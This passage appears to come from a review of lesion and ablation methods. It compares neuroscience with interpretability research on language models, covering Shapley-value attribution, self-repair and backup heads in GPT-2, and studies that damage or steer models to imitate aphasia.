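However, the Shapley value is also 1/2 for each part when both are needed. In that case whichever part arrives second gets all the credit. To tell the two arrangements apart, we need the interaction between the parts:

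interaction = score(A and B) − score(only A) − score(only B) + score(neither)

The interaction is −1 when either part alone is enough and +1 when both are needed. A negative interaction means the parts can at least partly replace each other, and a positive one means they depend on each other.

A Shapley value is also a poor guide to what a part does in normal operation. Suppose a hospital has a backup generator that has never run because the mains supply has never failed. If the function is supplying electricity, the generator and the mains each get a value of 1/2. This equal split makes sense as a measure of what protects the hospital from a power cut, but it is misleading about where today's electricity came from, because all of it came from the mains.

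When many parts can do the same job, each gets little credit. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra. Losing one string player makes little difference because the others usually cover for them, so each player has a small value. The string players' values can still add up to a large number, because losing all of them would ruin the piece. Someone who looked only for individuals with large values would find the conductor and overlook the strings.

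### Lesioning in combination

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) argued that localizing function in even simple neuronal systems requires lesioning several parts at once. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which uses such lesions to estimate each part's contribution. The method was applied to a model of a nervous system and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a real one.

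A later experiment shows how different the two approaches can be. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, well below a human player's 1,652 but above the 148 of random play. When they removed neurons one at a time, two of the input neurons seemed most important, and removing neuron 0 had almost no effect. But when they cut connections one at a time, cutting neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage.

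This looks contradictory because removing neuron 0 removes that connection along with its ten others. A likely explanation is that the connection restrained the neuron. Without it, neuron 0 would keep working but send the wrong signals, which could be worse than sending none. Farah and McClelland had suspected something similar when their network did better after losing all the connections of one path than after losing 80% of them. So the damage from cutting the loop doesn't by itself show that neuron 0 was useful. Its Shapley value, the highest of all the neurons, is better evidence, because it means neuron 0 made a large difference on average once other neurons were missing too.

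Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a few pairs in which a second lesion undid the harm of the first. James Sprague had reported this effect in cats in 1966. After losing the visual cortex on one side, a cat ignored things on the opposite side, but a second lesion, in the midbrain, restored some of its responses. From the first lesion alone, one would conclude that the cortex was necessary for those responses. Their return shows that the rest of the brain could produce them and that another area had been suppressing them.

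This kind of analysis is difficult mainly because the number of combinations doubles with every added part. Twelve parts have 4,096 combinations, and the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a widely studied language model from 2019, have about 2 × 10⁴³. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders instead of testing every one. In the example with two alternatives, 1,000 orders would estimate each part's value of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.016. For GPT-2's heads, 1,000 orders would take up to 144,000 ablations, each tested on many sentences, which is feasible but far more work than 144 single ablations.

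Researchers who study patients cannot choose which combinations of parts are damaged. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* analysed 11 bundles of nerve fibres, plus the rest of the brain as a twelfth part, in stroke patients who neglected one side of space. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* divided the brain into 150 areas and a remainder, which gives more than 10⁴⁵ combinations. According to *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, early versions of the method needed full knowledge of how the network performs, or at least an approximation of it. No group of patients can supply full knowledge for 151 parts, so the results depend heavily on how well researchers estimate scores for combinations that no patient has. Areas that share an artery also tend to be damaged together in a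 stroke, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

The best-known case of a harmless ablation in a language model comes from GPT-2 small and the two-name task, where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the model's ability to do this task to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this on to three "name mover" heads, which then attend mostly to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

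When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun to supply the name. Only four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. This looks more like degeneracy than a set of spare copies.

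It also creates a problem for anyone testing a proposed circuit. Suppose that a model contains two circuits that can each do the task, and a researcher finds only one. That circuit reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, so its faithfulness is 100%, but the explanation leaves out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. For any set of parts *K*, removing *K* from the circuit should have the same effect as removing *K* from the whole model:

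incompleteness = | performance(circuit without *K*) − performance(model without *K*) |

If *K* is the circuit the researcher found, removing it leaves nothing of the explanation, but the model still works, so the incompleteness is large. Wang and colleagues' own circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole categories of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found one with an incompleteness of 3.09, against a normal gap of 3.56 between the names, so their circuit was missing something even though it included the backups.

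Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the answer than before, though this usually made up for only part of the loss.

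McGrath and colleagues noticed the effect because two measures of a layer's importance disagreed. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's answer. Its ablation effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer removes its direct effect and may also disrupt later layers.

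### How much does a model repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned this disagreement into a measure of self-repair for single attention heads:

self-repair = change in the logit of the correct token − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later parts of the model have made up for 60% of the loss.

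Rushing and Nanda tested several families of models on ordinary text instead of one narrow task, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the rest of the model made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair, but usually only in part. For the same head, self-repair could range from almost nothing on one token to more than the whole loss on another, so that the ablation improved the prediction. Some heads had large direct effects that bore no clear relation to the effect of ablating them.

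Part of the repair came from a source that has nothing to do with backups. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number *S* that is proportional to the stream's overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains is amplified. If no other part responds, the change is

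change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has taken over its work. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that, in many layers, normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly, and in one small model it often raised the correct logit when the removed head was a helpful one.

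Another part came from neurons that normally counteract the head. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions. The logit falls by 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for much of it, but not the same ones each time. In one model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

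Rushing and Nanda also proposed a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer receives a draft of the answer and revises it toward a better one. Several heads may be able to supply a missing name. The earliest usually does so, which signals to later heads that the name is no longer missing. If the earliest head is ablated, that signal is absent and a later head supplies the name instead. Two findings support this hypothesis. The GPT-2 backups began to copy names when they were given the input that the name movers normally receive, and on general text they sometimes copied names without any ablation. But the model did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that do very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, so the hypothesis probably covers only some kinds of work.

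When ablating a head does little harm, the mechanism determines what we can infer about the head. If a backup replaced it or normalisation hid its loss, the head was doing the job. In the case of normalisation, another form of ablation might reveal this. With anti-erasure, whether the head was doing the job depends on whether we mean its direct contribution or its net effect. The head added 1 to the logit, but the model's answer benefited by only 0.3 because later neurons always cancelled most of that contribution.

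### Backups that nobody can see until something breaks

If a backup does nothing in the intact model, ablating it alone has no effect, just as ablating an irrelevant head has no effect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that no score based on how such a head behaves in the intact model has to distinguish the two cases. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect has grown:

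growth = effect of ablating the head with the primaries gone − effect with the primaries present

In the name task, removing the three name movers reduced the gap between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. Ranking heads by how much their contributions grew placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

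Gong and colleagues also tested whether any serious damage would have pointed to the same heads. They removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much harm, and the ranking then performed slightly worse than chance. When they removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had been preventing some of the harm.

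The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of mechanism, heads with more growth tended to do more repair, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 is perfect. Researchers also have to know which primary heads to remove, so they can't use the method if they haven't yet found any of the alternatives.

### Is it repair at all?

"Self-repair" suggests that a part changes what it does when another part fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that nothing of the kind happens, and that what looks like repair is a part continuing to follow the same rule. The paper measures how strongly the model's central signal for "true" or "false" is present, on a scale λ where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. Within this range, the contribution of a later part is roughly a straight line:

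contribution = baseline + slope × λ

A part with a negative slope is a counterweight. Suppose the central signal contributes 5λ to the right answer and a counterweight contributes 1 − 3λ. In the intact model (λ = 1), they contribute 5 and −2, for a total of 3. Removing the signal (λ = 0) leaves 0 and 1, for a total of 1. The total falls by only 2, even though the signal was worth 5, because the counterweight no longer opposes the signal, but it looks as though the counterweight is compensating for the damage.

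In four language models, 68 of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. This extends Rushing and Nanda's anti-erasure and helps explain self-repair, because a model can have counterweights for reasons unrelated to damage. Wang and colleagues had already suggested that heads that lower the right name's score might help GPT-2 hedge its predictions.

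The paper's claim that this one mechanism explains self-repair goes further than its evidence. The experiments in the four models used a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose parts whose output was connected to words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2's name circuit, the rule held for seven of the ten heads that could be tested. A straight line also doesn't establish what a part is for, because a backup that supplied a name in proportion to how much of it was missing would produce the same negatively sloped line.

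Opposition between parts seems common in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Ablating a layer in such a model also removes the next layer's correction of it, so the harm will understate what the ablated layer wrote. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern, so its backup heads must have another explanation.

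### Is there only one group of neurons that matters?

Researchers often show that a group of neurons matters by removing it and changing the model's answer. In an example from Cammarata's essay on interpretable neurons, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when a group of 18 neurons is removed. Removing 18 random neurons makes little difference. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a demonstration needs and whether other neurons would work as well. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz used four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each group had 12 neurons, which made it possible to test all 4,096 subsets.

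Three of the models answered questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 selected neurons with their activity when the model was asked only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", to see whether the model would then prefer "Simba".

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
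| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Preference changed by 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Preference changed by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference changed by either of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough. Separate alternatives existed for 17 of the 28 questions on which the full group worked.

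Alternatives were much more common when the model had low confidence, which Yavuz measured as the margin between the logits of the right answer and the intermediate one. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but a difference of this kind is expected from simple arithmetic. If 12 neurons can each shift the margin by 0.5, overcoming a margin of 1.2 takes three neurons, so the group contains four separate subsets that work. Overcoming a margin of 3.2 takes seven, and 12 neurons are too few for two separate sets of that size. The number of alternatives therefore depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer.

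These alternatives also differ from the backups in GPT-2, which keeps its answer after losing the name movers because other heads can supply the name. In Yavuz's experiment, interfering with either subset was enough to change the answer, even when the other was untouched. There may therefore be several ways to change an answer, and finding one of them does not identify a unique set of neurons responsible for it.

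In a separate experiment, Yavuz tested the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, on questions about capital cities. Zero ablation of 12 selected neurons reduced the margin of the right answer by 27%, while ablating random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. The neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, typically differing from its average by 0.12, compared with a usual size of about 2.5. Like the part in the earlier example that always outputs 5, the neurons supplied something the model needed, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

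On the two-step questions, the two methods gave more similar results. For a group of neurons that Yavuz had selected by zero ablation in Qwen3-1.7B, substituting values from an unrelated question did about as much harm as substituting zeros. All of these results cover only the 12 neurons selected for each question, mostly for their strong individual effects. This selection could easily have missed neurons that matter only in combination, or a dormant backup.

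### Recovery by relearning

Self-repair differs from the partial recovery people often make in the months after a stroke. Self-repair happens within a single run of the model. No weights change, and if the researcher restores the ablated head, the later parts return to what they were doing before. Recovery by relearning changes the connections and may leave a different part of the system performing the task.

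Neuropsychologists usually test patients after the brain has had time to change. If a patient reads normally a year after an injury, it is hard to tell whether the patient already had a second way of reading or has learned one since. Areas far from a lesion can also work poorly for a while after losing their usual input (diaschisis), and some early improvement may occur simply because those areas recover.

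Modellers can watch relearning happen. In 1996 Plaut lesioned a network that mapped spelling to meaning, like the ones he and Shallice had used to study deep dyslexia, and then retrained it on some of the words. How well it recovered depended on where the damage was. When the damage was close to the meanings, the network relearned quickly and also improved on words left out of the retraining. Those other words improved much less when the damage was close to the letters. This is because words with related meanings need similar weight changes within the system for meaning, so relearning "cat" there helps with "dog", while relearning "cat" near the letters may not help with "cot".

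Plaut's networks also recovered more broadly when he retrained them on unusual members of a category than on typical ones. This suggested that therapists might do better to start with unusual words, though most people would try typical ones first. Nobody could have made this prediction by looking only at what the networks had lost immediately after the lesion.

Relearning makes a late test unreliable evidence about the original system. The damaged part may have been essential before the injury even if the ability has since returned. Any remaining difficulty may reflect the reorganized system as much as the original one, which is why Welbourne and Lambon Ralph retrained their damaged reading network before comparing it with patients. Relearning that builds new components would also violate Caramazza's transparency premise.

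Researchers can check whether a language model could already work without a part or had to adapt to its loss. They ablate the part, test the model immediately, and then train it further with the part still missing. If the model performs well on the first test, it could already manage without the part. If it performs poorly at first but improves with training, other parts had to learn to do what the missing part did.

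Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 on the name task and found that self-repair of head 9.9, one of the name movers, increased steadily. The paper suggests that fine-tuning may have created more backup heads, but it did not test this. If this is right, ablating the same head could do less harm after fine-tuning because more heads could compensate, even if the ablated head had been contributing as much as it did before fine-tuning.

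## Do damaged language models develop aphasia?

Clinicians distinguish types of aphasia by how fluently people speak, how well they understand others, and whether they can repeat what they hear. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases, often without small words like "the" or endings like "-ed", but they understand others fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently and sometimes at length, but their speech has little content and contains wrong words and sounds, and they understand others poorly. People with anomic aphasia, usually the mildest type, speak fluently and understand well, but they often can't find a word and describe what they mean instead.

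A written story reveals only some of the signs of aphasia. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a study of eleven lesioned language models, had to treat anomic aphasia and conduction aphasia as one type because people with conduction aphasia have trouble repeating what they hear, and a story doesn't test repetition. A model whose text reads like Broca's aphasia has likewise shown only one of the signs that clinicians look for. Several groups have produced such text since 2025, but it is much less clear that any of their lesions gave a model a stable disorder like a patient's.

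### An older model of naming errors

Long before language models, researchers tested computer models of aphasia on the errors patients make when they name pictures. A patient shown a picture of a cat might say "dog", a semantic error, or "rat", a mixed error, which is similar in both meaning and sound. Both kinds of error also occur in deep dyslexia. Other patients might say "mat", a formal error, which is similar only in sound, or "pen", which is unrelated. Some produce a non-word such as "cag", which clinicians call a neologism.

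In 1997 the psychologist Gary Dell and colleagues explained these errors with a network of units for features of meaning, words and speech sounds. Connections run in both directions between features and words, and between words and sounds. At each moment, a unit keeps part of its activation and receives more from the units connected to it:

new activation of *j* = (1 − decay) × old activation of *j* + Σ*ᵢ* strength × activation of *i* + noise

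Naming a picture takes two steps. First, the picture activates the features of "cat", and activation spreads through the network. "Dog" also becomes active because it shares features with "cat". Some activation reaches the sounds and flows back to the words, so "mat" becomes active because it shares sounds with "cat", and "rat" gains activation from both shared features and shared sounds. The network then selects the most active word. In the second step, that word receives a burst of activation, and the network selects the most active sounds. A mistake in the first step produces a wrong word, while a mistake in the second often produces a non-word.

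Dell's group simulated brain damage by weakening all the network's connections or making activation decay faster. They adjusted these two settings for each of 21 patients until the network made each type of error in roughly the same proportion as the patient. In 2000 Foygel and Dell replaced these settings with two others, the strength of the connections between meanings and words and of those between words and sounds. This made the damage easier to interpret, because weak connections to meaning mostly cause wrong words, while weak connections to sounds mostly cause non-words.

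A patient's scores for correct answers and the five kinds of error add up to 100%, so five of the six can vary freely. A network with two settings can produce only a small part of the possible combinations, so the model could have failed to match the patients' scores. Ruml and Caramazza objected in 2000 that it had not fitted the patients very closely, and that the fit gave little support to the model's particular assumptions.

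Fixing the settings and then predicting something else is more convincing. Dell's group did some of this too, using the settings chosen from each patient's naming to predict how well the patient would repeat words. On their account, repetition requires only the second step.

### A lesion for every patient

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* took the same patient-by-patient approach with LLaVA 1.6, a general-purpose model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers asked it to name the 175 pictures of the Philadelphia Naming Test in one word each. It named 158 correctly, so they used only those and scaled the results up to 175.

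They damaged one of the model's 40 layers at a time by adding noise to the weights of randomly chosen units. Using ten noise levels and ten settings for the share of units affected gave 4,000 kinds of lesion. They repeated each with 50 random seeds, which produced 200,000 damaged models. A classifier then labeled each response as correct, no response or one of the five kinds of error. It agreed with speech-language pathologists on 89% of answers.

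The researchers then looked for the lesion that best matched each of 278 stroke patients. They counted a category as matched if the model's score and the patient's differed by no more than two standard deviations of the variation seen when people take the test twice. For 97.8% of the patients, at least one damaged model matched in six or more of the seven categories, and for 79.5%, at least one matched in all seven.

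These figures are less impressive given that the search had 200,000 chances to match each patient. When the researchers kept each patient's best kind of lesion but took the median over the 50 seeds, only 55.8% of patients still had six matching categories. Five lesions picked at random included a match this good for 34.9% of patients, and five artificial profiles generated from the statistics of the model's errors did so for 25.8%. The random lesions therefore did only a little better than the artificial profiles, and no better when five matching categories were enough.

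Some categories were also easy to match. The tolerance for neologisms was about 23 answers out of 175, while the average patient produced 14. A lesion that caused no neologisms would therefore have matched any patient who produced up to about 23.

LLaVA failed most clearly at reproducing formal errors. These were the patients' most common spoken error, making up about 20 of 175 answers, or 12%, but they reached only about 8% of LLaVA's answers even at the most susceptible layer. Patients who made mainly formal errors made them on an average of 38% of the pictures, and four of the six patients without a good match were in this group. A model could also miss this category completely and still match a patient in the other six categories.

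The researchers argue that because LLaVA does not look up words by their sound, damage is more likely to produce a non-word than a real word that sounds similar. In Dell's network, these real-word errors, called formal errors, arise because activation flows back from sounds to words. LLaVA also produces spelling rather than speech. One of the study's examples of a formal error is "pair" for "pear", which a clinician listening to a patient would have marked correct.

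We also can't infer where a patient's damage is from the best-fitting lesion. The researchers used two methods to choose a lesion for each of six patients, and the methods never produced the same result. For one patient, the first method gave noise in 10% of the units of layer 10, while the second gave stronger noise in 30% of the units of layer 34. Restricting the damage to the units most engaged in naming hardly changed the share of patients matched. The researchers therefore claim that the model's errors correspond to the patients' errors, but not that their causes do.

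### Types of aphasia and individual symptoms

Other studies have used sentences instead of single words. In papers from 2025 and 2026, Yifan Wang and colleagues lesioned mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. According to the summary of this work in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, removing specialised experts produced language resembling Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, which the researchers checked against patients' speech and a clinical test. Retraining the remaining parts restored some of the lost ability.

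In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) recorded individual symptoms because they thought comparisons with whole types of aphasia could be misleading. People with the same diagnosis can have different symptoms, and a model may resemble Broca's aphasia more than any other type without resembling it closely.

They lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each by setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero. The damaged models answered 20 prompts that asked them to write a few sentences, show that they understood words and sentences, or repeat something. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 112,426 answers for symptoms. It also checked 6,000 passages from AphasiaBank, a database of recorded speech. Of these, 5,000 came from people with five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it.

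| Symptom | AphasiaBank passages | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had rated, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in people, but only three did in the models. The symptoms fitted a classical type of aphasia in 50 of the 306 human texts and in none of the 255 model texts. This weakens the comparison more than the different rates do, because a syndrome is a combination of symptoms.

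Roll and colleagues also found that lesioned models still assigned higher probabilities to the speech of healthy people than to that of patients, and that the lesions did not reduce this difference.

Some of the differences may come from the method. The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes repetition loops more likely. When the researchers allowed for variation between models and between collections of speech, they could no longer be sure that loops and related symptoms were more common in models than in people. People still had reliably more problems with meaning, grammar, fluency and sounds.

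Another difficulty is that the comparison is between speech and writing. Healthy speakers also hesitate and restart sentences, and transcripts preserve this, while language models normally write without it. This could explain part of the difference in fluency, but it is less likely to explain why people's meaning was unclear three times as often.

Roll and colleagues also examined the opposite inference, from symptoms to what parts of a model do. Damage to feed-forward layers caused slightly more vague, formulaic and off-topic text than damage to attention did. The difference was reliable and remained when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. Damage in early layers caused more problems with meaning and grammar, while problems with sounds and fluency peaked somewhat past the middle of the model.

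However, the depth at which damage causes a given symptom seems to differ between models. Roll and colleagues found that neologisms peaked after damage to the first half of their models, whereas in LLaVA they were concentrated after damage to roughly the last third of the layers. Locating the source of neologisms in one of these models would therefore give the wrong location for the other.

### Searching for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

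*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, the October 2026 study that combined anomic and conduction aphasia, instead started with a type of aphasia and searched for a lesion that would produce it. It tested models from four families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on two tasks that AphasiaBank also uses: telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

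They first trained a classifier on 2,584 transcripts from AphasiaBank and 259 outputs of malfunctioning models, which they called "model scrambles". The classifier sorted text into healthy speech, Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, anomic or conduction aphasia, and scrambles.

Without a class for scrambles, a search for lesions that cause aphasia can count gibberish as aphasia. In 2025 Chengcheng Wang and colleagues chose lesions by how closely the model's wording resembled that of different groups of patients. When the researchers applied Wang's method to six of their own models, their classifier labelled 35 of 47 answers as scrambles. Wang's method also classified one undamaged model's Cinderella story as Broca's aphasia.

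The new search had three steps:

1. Ablate each attention head on its own and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then considers the target, such as Broca's aphasia.
2. Ablate the top head, then the top two, and so on, until the probability exceeds 50%.
3. Restore any heads that aren't needed to keep it above 50%.

The researchers ran this search on 11 models and two tasks, with three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type. It found a lesion that produced the target in 54 of the 66 cases: all 22 for aphasia of any type, 17 of 22 for Wernicke's and 15 of 22 for Broca's. The lesions ranged from one head to 578. After losing 101 heads, Llama-2-13B-chat began its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", though it still answered yes when asked whether it knew the story.

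Experts agreed with the classifier's labels on 90% of the lesioned models' answers, but the labels for particular types of aphasia are not always convincing. For example, the classifier labelled "You have to ask for it!" as Broca-like, though it is a grammatical sentence. The classifier was also poor at recognising Wernicke's aphasia in people. Only about half of the transcripts it labelled Wernicke's came from someone with that diagnosis, excluding transcripts that also appeared in its training data.

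### Why a successful search proves little

Suppose that one lesion in a thousand happens to produce a Broca-like answer, even though the model is organised nothing like the human brain. A search that tries 5,000 independent lesions will find at least one such answer with probability

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

These numbers are invented, and the lesions in a real search are neither random nor independent. But the search in the October study could also test thousands of lesions, and it kept the ones its classifier rated highest. If a search would probably succeed whether or not a model has a part for grammar, its success is little evidence that the model has one.

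The search does show that damaged models can produce such answers, which was not guaranteed. Of the 66 searches, 12 failed, and searches guided by other measures failed much more often. To find out whether a lesion has caused anything like a disorder, though, we have to test the damaged model on prompts not used in the search.

The researchers gave the models with Broca and Wernicke lesions the other story task and five new prompts, such as "Tell me about your first job". Only one of the 184 answers long enough to score showed the intended type of aphasia, whereas a person with Broca's aphasia still has it when the subject changes.

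The lesions did cause more general damage on other prompts. A language model that checked the new answers for 19 symptoms of aphasia found a median of 2.7 per answer, compared with none before the lesions. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the median score fell from 8.5 to 4. Every lesion in the two Llama models reduced their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about world history from around 70% to roughly the 25% expected from guessing.

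Patients with Broca's aphasia should understand language better than patients with Wernicke's. The models' scores on the short questions showed the opposite pattern, with a median, based on the study's individual results, of 2 out of 15 for the Broca lesions and 4 for the Wernicke lesions. The comparison is rough because five of the questions tested repetition and the two sets of lesions came from different mixtures of models, but there is no sign that the Broca lesions spared comprehension.

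### Were there separate parts for the two types?

The researchers concluded that they had isolated language functions in particular circuits, though the circuits were "densely entangled". When a model had both a Broca and a Wernicke lesion for the same task, the two lesions shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller one. Across all such pairs, the lesions shared 517 heads, about three times as many as expected by chance.

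Much of this overlap probably comes from heads whose removal disrupts answers generally. Removing a head that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like too. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.93, so both searches started with similar lists of heads. Some heads were also tied in both rankings and entered the lesions only because they came early in the model, but the overlap remained well above chance without them.

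Partly repairing a lesion gives more reason to doubt that it had removed a specific ability. Restoring a single head's normal output while the model read the prompt was usually enough to stop the answer from counting as the intended type. The classifier labeled 80% of these answers scrambles and only 13% healthy speech. If the lesion had removed an ability, we might expect partial repair to bring some of it back.

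This fragility is partly a product of the search, which usually stopped only when restoring any one of the heads still lesioned would have brought the classifier's probability down to 50% or below. A small change could therefore undo the lesion's effect, even when the probability was well above 50%. If restoring one head undoes the effect, that doesn't show the head was essential for grammar, because restoring any other head in the lesion would usually have done the same.

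Restoring all the heads while the model read the prompt, but leaving them out while it wrote the answer, undid the effects of 53 of the 54 lesions. The damage therefore mainly affected how the model processed the prompt. This is odd for Broca's aphasia, which impairs speaking more than understanding. But the two are less separate in a language model, because it keeps using its internal activity from the prompt while it writes.

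### Making an undamaged model sound aphasic

The same researchers also steered undamaged models towards aphasia. For each type, they had the model read transcripts of patients and of healthy people, and calculated the difference in its average internal activity:

direction = average activity on patients' transcripts − average activity on healthy people's transcripts

They then added a multiple of this difference to the residual stream after one layer. They chose the layer and strength using one of the two story tasks and tested the model on the other task and the five new prompts. Two experts labelled the answers, and the table shows how often at least one of them recognised each type.

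| Answers to new prompts | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards Broca's aphasia | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Steered towards Wernicke's aphasia | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

Steering usually produced the same type of speech on a new subject, unlike the lesions. The classifier was stricter than the experts, but its results showed the same contrast. It assigned the intended type to 67 of 153 steered answers and to one of 139 answers from lesioned versions of the same models.

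The directions for the two types were very similar, with a cosine similarity (1 means identical) typically between 0.79 and 0.90. Most of each direction represented what the two types of aphasic speech have in common, and a smaller part distinguished them. When the researchers isolated the smaller part for Wernicke's aphasia and added only that, the classifier labelled the answer Wernicke-like in all 22 combinations of model and task.

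So the models have internal patterns for how people with different types of aphasia talk, and can use them on new subjects. Steering isn't evidence that damage causes aphasia in a model, though. The researchers calculated the steering directions from patients' own words, so some resemblance to patients was expected, just as models steered with sentences about depression sound depressed. Steering also shows that a model can produce aphasic text with all its parts working, so such text is weaker evidence about what a lesion has removed.

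The researchers also tried to repair the lesions with steering, by removing the corresponding aphasia direction from the residual stream. This undid 53 of the 54 lesions, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambles. Removing a random direction undid 50 or 51. The first result alone would have looked like a specific treatment for the disorder, but because random directions did nearly as well, it seems that almost any disturbance would have changed the answers.

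Another experiment in the study helps explain why it is hard to reproduce patients' speech by damaging a model. A lesion can make a patient's transcripts more probable without making the model's own answers resemble the patient's speech. The researchers trained some lesions to raise the probability of the target patients' transcripts and lower that of everyone else's. They succeeded at both in 90 of 126 attempts, but the models' own answers reached the target in only 25.

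### Why the studies disagree

The naming study and the study by Roll and colleagues mostly address different questions, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. In the naming study, each patient needed only one good match among 200,000 damaged models, whereas Roll and colleagues averaged over all their lesions. A few lesions can match a patient well even if most look unlike aphasia, and Roll and colleagues did find some resemblance when they selected the closest profiles.

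The tasks also allow different failures. A one-word answer leaves little room to wander off topic or lose track of a sentence, so naming tests miss many of the differences that appear in longer text. The naming study cites research on 382 stroke survivors in which naming tests alone also missed about 37% of those who had trouble with repetition and comprehension.

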